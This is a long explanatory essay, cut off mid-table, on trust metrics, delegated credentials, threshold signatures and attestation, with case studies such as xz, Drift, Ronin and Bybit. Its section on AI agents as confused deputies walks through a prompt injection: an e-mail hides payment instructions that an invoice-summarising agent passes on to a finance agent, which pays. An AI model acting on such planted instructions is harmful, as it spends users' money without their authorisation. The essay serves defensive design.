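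In the comments on *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman's blog post about the flaw, Matt Brubeck objected that the attack required deceived members to certify other honest people, whom Mallory doesn't control. Ruderman replied that the deceived members only had to certify one of Mallory's accounts, which could then certify the rest, and Brubeck agreed. The figure of 9,999 is still an upper limit, because trust has to reach the 400 members through the rest of the network before they can pass it on, and there may not be enough spare trust to reach that figure.

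Ruderman preferred PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which is mathematically close to EigenTrust. He proved that an attacker's pages can gain at most a fixed multiple of the score that the deceived pages had before the attack. Google's founders set the equivalent of a to 0.15, which makes the multiple about 5.7. The proof assumes that none of the starting allowance goes to the attacker's own pages, so PageRank also needs well-chosen seeds.

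Neither method helps when members vouch carelessly for a single account. Someone joined Advogato as "rms", the initials of the free-software pioneer Richard Stallman. Ruderman found that 288 members had certified the account as a Master, and the site's algorithm gave it that rank. One of those members certified it as a tribute to Stallman, knowing it probably wasn't him. Even so, Levien reported very little spam or abuse after about 18 months, when the site had more than 1,000 active members, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

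### Why the answer has to depend on who is asking

EigenTrust and Advogato both start from particular peers or members. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, explained why a starting point like this is necessary. They called a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so that renaming the users changes nothing. They proved that every symmetric function is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

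Mallory can create one false account for each real user and copy every statement of trust between the real users. The network then consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the real half from the copy, so it must give the most trusted user's copy, which Mallory controls, the same top score as the original.

The argument doesn't apply to asymmetric functions, which compute trust from the point of view of a particular user or seed. If Alice starts from herself, she never reaches the copy, because nobody in the real half has vouched for anybody in it. Cheng and Friedman set out conditions under which functions based on paths or flows are immune to Sybil attacks.

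One way to avoid the NostrAgent problem is to score a stranger by only the best single path from Alice. Mallory's twelfth account would then score 0.09 whether there was one invented account in the middle or a thousand. But honest strangers would also get no credit for having several independent friends in common with Alice, because she can't tell that evidence from the fabricated kind.

Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* likewise describes fully personal scores as necessary for a Sybil-proof system. With such scores, a seller no longer has a single public reputation. Alice and Dave may get different scores for the same seller, and both may be right, because they have different reasons to believe the people who connect them to the seller.

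### SybilLimit and its assumptions

Researchers then looked for starting points in ordinary friendships. Haifeng Yu and colleagues presented SybilGuard in 2006 and an improved version, SybilLimit, in 2008. Both assume that Mallory can create any number of accounts and friendships between them, but struggles to make friends with real people. A friendship between an honest user and a false account is called an attack edge. If there are few of these, they form a narrow bridge between the honest part of the network and Mallory's part.

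The systems use random walks, which move from friend to friend along randomly chosen links:

1. Alice's software starts many short walks from her account, and Carol's does the same from hers.
2. It records the last link of each walk.
3. If one of Alice's walks ends on the same link as one of Carol's, Alice's software considers accepting Carol.
4. It also limits how many accounts it accepts through each of those links.

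Honest users' walks mostly stay among honest users and soon spread across the whole network, so Alice's and Carol's are likely to meet. Walks from Mallory's accounts rarely cross the bridge. When some do, step 4 limits how many accounts they can bring in.

SybilLimit accepts at most O(log n) false accounts per attack edge, where n is the number of honest users. This limit only doubles when n grows from a thousand to a million. SybilGuard's limit grows roughly with the square root of n. In experiments with a million users, SybilLimit accepted around 200 times fewer false accounts than SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind could improve on SybilLimit by more than a logarithmic factor.

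As in Advogato, the limit applies to each mistake by an honest user, however many accounts Mallory has, so the guarantee is weak if such mistakes are common. In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, Anh called SybilGuard's assumption about real-life relationships "quite strong." Chen, Zhu and Xiong later made the same objection to earlier defences in general, arguing that attack edges could be numerous enough to make them inaccurate. On a website where people accept friend requests from strangers, an attractive photograph may be enough for Mallory to gain these edges.

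Bimal Viswanath and colleagues raised a different problem in 2010, when they compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar systems. They found that, despite their different methods, all four ranked accounts by how well connected they were to the trusted starting account, then set a cutoff. In effect, the systems were finding the starting user's community.

That works if all honest people form one well-mixed community, but many real networks contain several communities. Suppose Alice belongs to a close group of developers in Prague who have only a few links to an equally close group in Nairobi. Because the links are so few, the Nairobi group looks to her just like a cluster of false accounts. A strict cut-off excludes honest people in Nairobi, and a looser one lets in Mallory's false accounts. Viswanath and colleagues also found that Mallory does much better if he aims his few attack edges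 at people close to the starting user.

A trust metric that uses only the pattern of friendships cannot resolve this. Alice would need other information, such as whether anyone has met the people in Nairobi or what those people have been doing on the network.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer over SSH took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, the compression tool with the invented maintainer that supporters of new identity credentials have cited. Someone had hidden code in xz that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. The bad versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora but few ordinary servers.

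The account that planted the code used the name Jia Tan and had begun sending in useful changes in 2021. Lasse Collin, who had looked after xz for years, was then its only maintainer. In the spring of 2022, other accounts started complaining on the project's mailing list. One, under the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Another, under the name Dennis Ens, suggested that Collin hand over some of the work. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Within a year Jia Tan was publishing releases.

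The complaining accounts seem to have done little else, and many people who later read the messages inferred from the accounts' timing and behaviour that whoever ran Jia Tan had also run them. Collin had even less evidence in 2022. He saw several people who wanted the same thing, which is the situation Douceur described, in which one entity presents several identities to somebody who can't examine them.

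No trust metric was involved, and one probably wouldn't have helped. The accounts made a tired maintainer feel that he was letting his users down. They didn't vouch for Jia Tan, so an algorithm would have found no suspicious ring of recommendations. Jia Tan earned a reputation through two years of real contributions, much as EigenTrust's spies earned theirs by sending good files.

Advogato and SybilLimit restrict how many false accounts one mistake can let in, but the xz attacker needed only one. Kamvar and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in EigenTrust, where a peer that sends 99 good files and then one with a virus keeps its high score. They thought this was tolerable on a network where people mostly exchanged music and films. But servers around the world run xz, and a single bad release from a trusted maintainer could have let an attacker into many of them.

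## Delegated credentials: passing on permission without passing on everything

Once the xz attacker became a maintainer, they could publish any code under the project's name. A trust metric helps people decide whom to accept, but it doesn't limit what an accepted person can do. Delegated credentials can set such limits by passing on permission only for particular actions, such as reading one folder until Friday.

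Giving someone permission is different from vouching for them. When a CA vouches for Carol's key, Alice learns whose key it is, but she still has to decide what to let Carol do. If Alice gives Carol a token for a folder, the folder's server checks only that the token is genuine and covers the request, and it may not need Carol's name.

Permission is also easier to limit than trust. Software can check that "read folder X" is part of "read all folders", so it can enforce attenuation by rejecting any delegated permission that is broader than the one it came from. Bob's opinion of Carol has no parts that software could compare in this way.

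### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happens when a program has more permission than the person using it. Around 1977, Hardy worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output.

1. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory.
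2. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
3. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was acting for two parties. It had the customer's permission to write the customer's output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which permission it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

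Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare first let programs switch explicitly between their two sources of permission, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for their own output file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records to give the compiler. Hardy's later employer built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, though he was describing his own company's product.

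### SPKI and the argument over how far permission may travel

In the 1990s a group of engineers tried to put permissions into certificates. An ordinary certificate links a key to a name, so a server needs a second document to link the name to a permission. Ellison et al. (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, objected that an attacker can get in by subverting the issuer of either document. They also argued that the information a server needs is "almost never the spelling of a keyholder's name." Their Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) linked the permission directly to the key.

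Their main example was a firewall protecting a US military network. A conventional firewall would need a huge list of who may enter, and rules about who may edit which parts of it. With SPKI it needs only one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense's key delegate access. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted man may use one protocol but may not pass that permission on. The firewall can check the chain without any other information about the Defense Department.

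The group disagreed about how to control such chains:

- **No control:** If Carol may use a permission but not delegate it, she can still lend somebody her private key or set up a machine that signs their requests. A ban therefore doesn't work, and it may encourage people to share keys.
- **Yes or no:** The issuer decides whether the holder may delegate. The US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare their own software exportable, but want a direct legal agreement with each one.
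- **Counting:** The issuer sets the maximum number of further steps, as a path-length limit does in a CA's certificate.

The original design limited how many times a permission could be passed on, but the group settled on a simple yes or no to whether the holder could pass it on. It is hard to predict how many steps people will need, since someone may want to add one just to create a temporary key for a laptop. Limiting the number of steps also doesn't limit how many people receive the permission. If every holder can pass it to 100 others, two steps are enough to reach 10,000 people.

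The group acknowledged that a ban on delegation was imperfect. It works only if people value their private keys too much to lend them, or keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Where delegation was allowed, a holder could pass on all or part of a permission, but never more.

SPKI was also strict about revocation. If a certificate depended on a revocation list, the server needed a current list before it could accept the certificate. An attacker therefore couldn't keep a revoked certificate working by blocking updates, but a failure to deliver the list also locked out honest users. SPKI remained an experimental specification, and few systems adopted it.

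### Macaroons

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short fingerprint. Without the key, nobody can work out the fingerprint for a new text, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose a storage service has a secret key, K, and H is the keyed hash. Alice wants her assistant Bob to read her files, and Bob wants Carol to help with one project.

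1. The service gives Alice a token with the text "Alice's files" and the fingerprint S₀ = H(K, "Alice's files").
2. Alice adds the condition "read only" and calculates S₁ = H(S₀, "read only"). She sends Bob both pieces of text and S₁, but not S₀.
3. Bob adds "folder X only" and calculates S₂ = H(S₁, "folder X only"). He sends Carol all three pieces of text and S₂, but not S₁.

When Carol presents her token, the service starts with K and repeats the three calculations. If the result is S₂, nobody has altered the text. The service then checks that her request meets both conditions.

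Carol wants to remove "folder X only" so that she can read everything Bob can. For that she needs S₁, the fingerprint of the token without that condition, but she has only S₂ and can't reverse the hash to get S₁. If she changes "read only" to "read and write", the service will compute a different fingerprint from hers. But she can add another condition, such as "before 6 p.m.", because she needs only S₂ as the key for the next step.

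Bob still has his own token, so he could give Carol the wider access, but he can't give her more than Alice gave him. Alice can't stop Carol from passing her token to Mallory, since anyone who holds a plain macaroon can use it. Macaroons allow unlimited delegation, which the SPKI group was divided over, but they let holders safely delegate less access than they have.

Alice can reduce this risk with a condition that requires fresh proof from another service, such as proof that Carol is logged in. The storage service must also understand every condition and reject any it doesn't recognise, because Bob's restriction would have no effect if the service ignored it.

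The Python Package Index, where programmers download Python software, uses macaroons for the tokens that let developers upload new versions. Only services that know the secret key can check a macaroon, so a newer design called Biscuits uses public-key signatures, which any service can check.

### Recording who acts for whom

Many websites and apps use OAuth, a standard that lets Alice give an app access to her account at another service without giving it her password. The service issues the app a token with a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading her calendar.

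Problems arise when the app needs help from other programs. If it forwards Alice's token, the other programs receive all the permissions in the token and the service cannot tell them apart from the app. A 2020 extension called token exchange lets a program trade the token it has received for a new one. Suppose Alice's travel assistant uses a booking program, which needs to see her calendar:

| Token | On whose behalf | Who is acting now | Who acted before |
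|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original token | Alice | not stated | not stated |
| After the assistant exchanges it | Alice | travel assistant | not stated |
| After the booking program exchanges that | Alice | booking program | travel assistant |

The calendar service can now detect that the booking program is acting for Alice and apply rules that depend on both. This gives it some of the information that Tymshare's operating system lacked. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the last column is useful only for investigations.

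Token exchange is better at recording delegation than at limiting it. The server that issues the new token can narrow the permissions, but the standard leaves that to the server's own rules. The standard also allows tokens that name only Alice, and such a token doesn't show the service that anyone is acting for her.

### Credentials that expire within a week

Large websites often serve visitors from machines around the world, some of them run by other companies. Each machine needs a private key to prove that it represents the site. If the site owner copies the certificate's key to all of them, anyone who steals it from one machine can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers start rejecting it because the CA has revoked it.

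RFC 9345, an internet standard from 2023, lets a website's owner keep the main key in a safe place and use it to sign delegated credentials. Each credential contains a different public key and expires within seven days. The browser checks the site's certificate as usual and then checks the credential with the key in that certificate.

This kind of delegation stops after one step. The machine can use its credential to identify itself as the website, but it can't sign another credential that browsers would accept or claim any name that isn't in the site's certificate. The owner gets some of the benefit of a name-constrained intermediate CA without asking a CA to supply one, although the CA has to mark the site's certificate as suitable for delegation.

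Cloudflare, Facebook and Mozilla tested the method in 2019, before the standard was final. It hasn't become common, partly because it works only with browsers that support it. For other visitors, the site still needs a machine that can use the main key.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

An attack in August 2025 showed how much damage broad, long-lived tokens can do. Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales and support records. The attackers had gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, and from there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

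Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, all of which sell security products. The intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have given them access to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

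Salesforce's systems had no obvious reason to refuse the requests, because the tokens were genuine and the customers had authorised Drift to use them. Token exchange would have misleadingly recorded that Drift was acting for each customer, when intruders were using Drift's tokens.

Tighter limits would have helped. The intruders tried to use a stolen token against the login company Okta and failed because Okta accepted Drift's connections only from approved internet addresses, a restriction that worked like a condition on a macaroon. A limit on how many records Drift could export would also have reduced the losses, since a chat tool rarely needs to copy a company's whole support history.

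Shorter token lifetimes alone might not have been enough. OAuth apps often hold a second, longer-lived token that they use to obtain new access tokens, so a thief who takes both can keep renewing access. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the attackers' access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's tokens, which also cut off customers whose tokens nobody had misused.

### When the deputy is an AI agent

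An AI agent can also be a confused deputy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 works on how agents receive permission and traced one way it can go wrong:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the e-mails contains hidden instructions to make a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the task was only to read.
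4. The finance agent sends the request to a payment service with a valid credential.
5. The service recognises the credential and pays.

In Hardy's case a customer named the wrong file directly. Here the attacker only has to send an e-mail, and the language model may treat its text as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues want separate software to check each action before it happens, because a model's decision to use a tool doesn't show that the user allowed it.

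The loss of information between agents has been called the transitive delegation problem. Each agent may summarise the task for the next and leave out some of the user's limits. The final service may see a credential that identifies the program making the request but not the user it acts for, so the service can't tell whether the user authorised the action.

Cloud platforms from Amazon, Google and Microsoft already identify agents and restrict which tools or services they can use. According to the review, these controls don't link a request to the user's task, preserve the chain of delegation, or check whether earlier steps make the request dangerous. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to send e-mail, but doing one after the other could leak the file.

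Narrowing each permission doesn't fully solve that problem. An assistant with separate access to someone's calendar, location, e-mail and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the four would reveal alone. Researchers have suggested tracking where information came from and limiting how agents may combine it, but the review found no settled method.

### Proposed permission chains for agents

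In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out a broader plan. They point out that the Model Context Protocol, which connects many assistants to their tools, gives callers all of a tool's functions, with no built-in way to limit them to, say, reading. They suggest tokens based on macaroons or Biscuits, so that an agent with access to a shared drive could give a second agent read-only access to a single folder. Each later agent in the chain could add its own restrictions.

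They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent may grant. An agent may be able to do a task but know too little to judge whether another agent can do it. In Jøsang's terms, it deserves functional trust but not referral trust. Such an agent might need approval from an outside verifier before it delegates.

In this plan, permission shrinks with each delegation, but whoever accepted a task stays responsible for all of it. If Alice's agent hires Bob's agent, and Bob's agent hires Carol's, Alice's agent holds Bob's responsible for everything Carol's agent does. Bob's agent checks the work of Carol's agent and signs a report on it. Alice's agent checks whether Bob's agent is good at checking, perhaps by relying on a certificate from a third party.

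The paper acknowledges that responsibility can still disappear in a long chain. It proposes points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask the user for new authority. It sets out a framework and sample extensions to existing protocols but does not test them.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, built software that enforces some of these limits. When one agent calls another, the second may use only tools that the first is allowed to use, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. Its security rules can become stricter but not looser. In their evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of events that broke the rules, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The researchers designed the evaluation themselves, so independent tests might give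 different results.

### What happens at a company's border

Such software works best when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish that case from agents that share a platform under agreed rules and agents that meet on the open internet. In the last two cases, no single company can impose its controls on every agent.

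Stopping an action at the border can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so the assistant's security software stops the transaction. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

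Bhatia and Neuman want tokens to include a remedy for such cases, like releasing money the agent has reserved. No remedy can recover a deposit the user has forfeited, so they want the software to ask the user before it stops. They note that macaroons contain no instructions for undoing an action. Macaroons are also hard to withdraw quickly, because a service can check one without contacting a central server that would have a record of the withdrawal.

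Their other main argument concerns confidence scores, which an assistant may use to estimate how likely an action is to match what the user wanted. The assistant could attach a score to a token, but the letting agency's agent wouldn't have the conversation or reasoning behind it. That agent could accept the score without checking it or make its own estimate, probably without the user's original request. Sending the evidence as well might expose private conversations to another company.

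Bhatia and Neuman think a score without evidence can be worse than none, because engineers may mistake it for a checked fact. If the score is missing, it is at least clear that the receiving agent has to judge for itself. The two companies may also have different norms about what is acceptable, so 0.9 at one may not mean the same at the other. Bhatia and Neuman suggest either sending a summary of the evidence that the other company can verify or leaving the score out. They don't know whether such a summary can be informative enough without revealing too much, and they conjecture that this is impossible in principle.

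Companies that often work together could try to learn what each other's scores mean, as Alice could learn how often Bob's recommended mechanics do a good job. Alice can see whether her car runs, but Bhatia and Neuman point out that nobody can directly observe what a user intended, and that users may accept a result they didn't want. Feedback would therefore be an unreliable guide to the scores, though it might still expose a company whose scores were consistently too high.

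## Requiring several independent signers

The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could use each one on its own. A company can make theft harder by requiring several people to approve an action. Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs approval from any k of n parties. GnuPG applies a version of this rule when it accepts a key that three marginally trusted introducers have signed. A browser accepts a certificate from any CA in its root store, which amounts to a 1-of-n rule.

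### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method requires only one number per person.

Suppose a company's private key is 5, and it wants any two of Bob, Dave and Erin to be able to use the key. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, a prime number.

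1. The company picks a random number, 4, and writes the formula 5 + 4x. On a graph this is a straight line that starts from the key, 5, at x = 0.
2. Bob's share is the value at x = 1, which is 9. Dave's is the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 after dividing by 11. Erin's is the value at x = 3, which is 17, or 6.
3. Bob and Dave can recover the key by doubling Bob's share and subtracting Dave's. That gives 16, or 5. The other pairs use similar formulas.

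Bob learns nothing about the key from his share alone. For every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line with that key passes through his point, so all eleven keys are equally likely. A 3-of-n rule uses a curve instead of a line, because it takes three points to fix the curve.

Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a share of its signing key on a magnetic card. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. But the machine briefly holds the whole key, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment can copy it.

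### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures let the holders of key shares sign together without ever combining those shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies one such method.

In the type of signature that FROST produces, the signer multiplies the private key by a challenge, a number that depends on the document. If the private key is 5 and the challenge is 3, the company needs 5 × 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Bob can calculate 2 × 9 × 3 = 54, or 10, and Dave can calculate −2 × 3 = −6, or 5. Their results add up to 15, or 4, the number the company needs, and neither has seen the other's share.

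Anyone who knew the challenge could calculate the shares from these results, so Bob and Dave each add a secret random number that they use only once. If Bob adds 7 and Dave adds 1, they each send 6, and the total is 12, which is 1 modulo 11. They also publish disguised versions of the random numbers, which let anyone with the company's public key check the total. The real protocol uses much larger numbers. Each signer also uses two random numbers, to prevent a forgery that worked against earlier methods.

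The result looks like an ordinary signature from a single signer, so existing software can check it but can't tell how many people took part.

If one dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, that dealer holds the whole key, and the participants must trust the dealer to delete it. They can avoid this only by generating the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. eMudhra's faulty script shows how much damage a single mistake in preparing keys can do.

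### What the extra signers are worth

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting any one signer's key in a given year, and the three chances are independent. Under a 2-of-3 rule the thief needs at least two keys:

- The chance of getting exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71%.
- The chance of getting all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

The rule fails about 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single signer.

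Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a fault that defeats all three signers at once, perhaps because they use the same flawed software. Engineers call this a common cause. The chance of failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%, and the common cause accounts for more than half of it.

Adding signers doesn't reduce the risk from the shared fault. A 5-of-9 rule would fail about 0.003% of the time if the signers were independent, but with the shared fault it would still fail 1% of the time. These percentages are invented. In practice, the probability of a shared fault is the hardest figure to estimate, because such faults are rare and often come from something nobody thought of as shared. The shared fault may also be a single attacker who has enrolled under several false identities.

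### Ronin: nine signers, one company

Ronin is a blockchain, or shared record of transactions, that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions, signed.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, an attacker compromised one employee through targeted messages, got into the company's systems and gained control of all four. The attacker still needed a fifth signature.

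Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attacker got Axie DAO's signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, for help. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attacker could use it.

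On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, together worth about $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much protection the bridge had lost. Assume again that each organisation has a 5% chance of a break-in, and that the other five validators were independent:

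| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 0.003% |
| One company runs four validators | 1.1% |
| That company can also sign for a fifth | 5% |

With the forgotten permission in place, the 5-of-9 rule was no safer than a single signer.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators. It raised the requirement from five signatures to eight, increased the number of validators to 11 and set a long-term goal of more than 100. But new validators help only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis had run 40 of 100 validators under a majority rule, the same employee's mistake would have given the attacker 40 of the 51 signatures needed.

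### Bybit: three signers, one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in an offline wallet that needed three signatures. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* puts the number of signers at six. The signers managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a web page run by another company. Each approved transactions on a hardware device that held their key.

On 21 February 2025 thieves emptied the wallet without stealing any of the signers' keys:

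1. They had taken over the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours, which helped them stay unnoticed.
2. They changed the web page so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
3. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer, and the page displayed it correctly.
4. When a signer approved the transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
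5. That transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet. They took 401,347 ether and other assets, worth $1.46 billion according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It had earlier attributed the Ronin theft to a North Korean group.

The rule itself worked as designed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the wallet's technology, reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the software that counts the signatures. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the security company Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The three signers had separate keys, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing.

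The signers could also check the transaction on their devices. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, the last of the three to sign, checked the web address and the destination shown on the page, but admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his device.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers could have seen. The false transaction differed from the real one in a few fields of code that most people cannot read. The most important difference was the type of operation, which changed from an ordinary transfer to one that runs outside code with the wallet's own powers. Bybit had legitimately approved that type of operation in January, so even a signer who checked carefully might have accepted the false transaction.

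Rivas and colleagues suggested a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, which the devices could describe in plain words. They also suggested a separate service to check each transaction against the company's rules before it goes through. Connolly and colleagues similarly recommend that signers in FROST check what they are signing, rather than sign whatever they are sent.

### Arrangements designed for independence

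The chain of signatures that protects the Domain Name System ends at a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in hardware modules at two sites in the United States. Its staff use the key about four times a year, in a public ceremony:

- Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN. At least three must attend, because the smartcards that activate the module are in boxes that only they can unlock.
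- The volunteers can't get to the boxes or the module without ICANN employees, who open the safes.
- ICANN publishes the script for the ceremony and broadcasts it live.
- The company Verisign, which signs the system's top level from day to day, sends in its own keys for the root key to sign. Its representative reads out a fingerprint of the request, and the others compare it with the one on the screen.

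Bybit lacked that last step. The people in the room learn what they are about to sign from a source other than the machine that will sign it. But they still share one module and one set of software, so a hidden flaw in either could affect them all.

The Update Framework, which security researchers introduced in 2010, applies k-of-n rules to software updates. A root file lists which keys may sign what, and how many signatures each job needs. The keys that approve new releases can stay offline, while a server uses a less powerful key to confirm every day or so that the list of releases is current. Someone who steals the server's key can hold back updates for a while, but can't get users to install malicious software.

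Enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign a replacement root file. Users' software can therefore follow the change automatically, which SSH software could not do when GitHub replaced its leaked key. When Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, set up its root keys in 2021, it gave them to five people from companies and universities, any three of whom can approve a change.

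The framework would not have stopped the xz attacker, who was authorised to publish releases. Requiring two maintainers to sign each release would have stopped the attack only if the second maintainer had found the hidden code.

CAs now use a similar rule for a different purpose. To confirm that Carol controls a domain, a CA typically asks her to put a random code on her website, then checks that it is there. Internet networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and Mallory can announce a false route that diverts the CA's request to his own server. Attackers did this in February 2022 to get a certificate for a domain used by KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service, and stole about $2 million.

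False routes often reach only part of the internet, so CA/Browser Forum rules have required CAs since September 2025 to repeat the check from several distant places and refuse the certificate if too many results disagree. The minimum rose in June 2026 to four remote locations, one of which may disagree, and will rise to five in December.

Only the network routes are independent here, because a single CA runs all the checks. The rule doesn't protect against an intruder inside the CA, as at DigiNotar. It also doesn't help if Mallory takes over Carol's web server, because every location will see the code he put there.

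### Delay, lost keys and vetoes

A k-of-n rule fails its users when too few signers are available, which happens once n − k + 1 of them are missing. If each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being unavailable, all independently, the two risks compare as follows:

| Rule | Thieves control enough signers | Too few signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
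| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 8 of 9 | less than 0.000001% | 7.1% |

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, as in 2-of-3 and 5-of-9, to balance the risk that too many signers are compromised against the risk that too few are available. Ronin's designers had chosen five of nine because some validators kept falling behind. After the threshold rose to eight of nine, any two validators could block every withdrawal, by accident or on purpose.

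Shamir considered the power to block useful for groups whose members distrust one another, provided that they choose k so that only a large enough minority can block. In FROST, one participant can spoil a signing attempt by sending a bad result. The software can identify that participant, and the group can try again without them if enough other signers remain. The software can't identify a signer who doesn't answer on its own, so the application has to detect this.

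A single problem can also keep several signers from signing. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed ICANN's ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some of them mailed ICANN the keys to their boxes and watched online. Everyone agreed to this, but it meant that ICANN held both those keys and the module. ICANN produced nine months of signatures at once instead of three so that it wouldn't have to repeat the arrangement soon.

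If a rule requires every keyholder to take part, losing one key can block the whole process. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes, and counting them required all three parts. One trustee permanently lost his part, so nobody could read the result. The association reran the election with a rule that any two of the three trustees could unlock the votes.

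## Hardware roots of trust: proving what software is running

Bybit's signers relied on an altered web page, and altered software may not reveal that it has changed. Attestation is a device's signed report of the software it has loaded. It avoids this problem because each program examines the next one before running it and stores the result in a security chip, where later programs can't rewrite it.

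### Measured boot

When a computer starts, a small program in read-only memory (ROM) runs first. It loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel loads applications. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash, or "measurement", to the security chip, which in most PCs is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

The chip has registers, small stores that each hold one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers used for this purpose. It can only "extend" a register, which makes the chip hash the old value together with the new measurement:

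new value = H(old value, measurement)

Suppose B, K and A are the measurements of the genuine bootloader, kernel and application:

| Step | Program in control | What it measures | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
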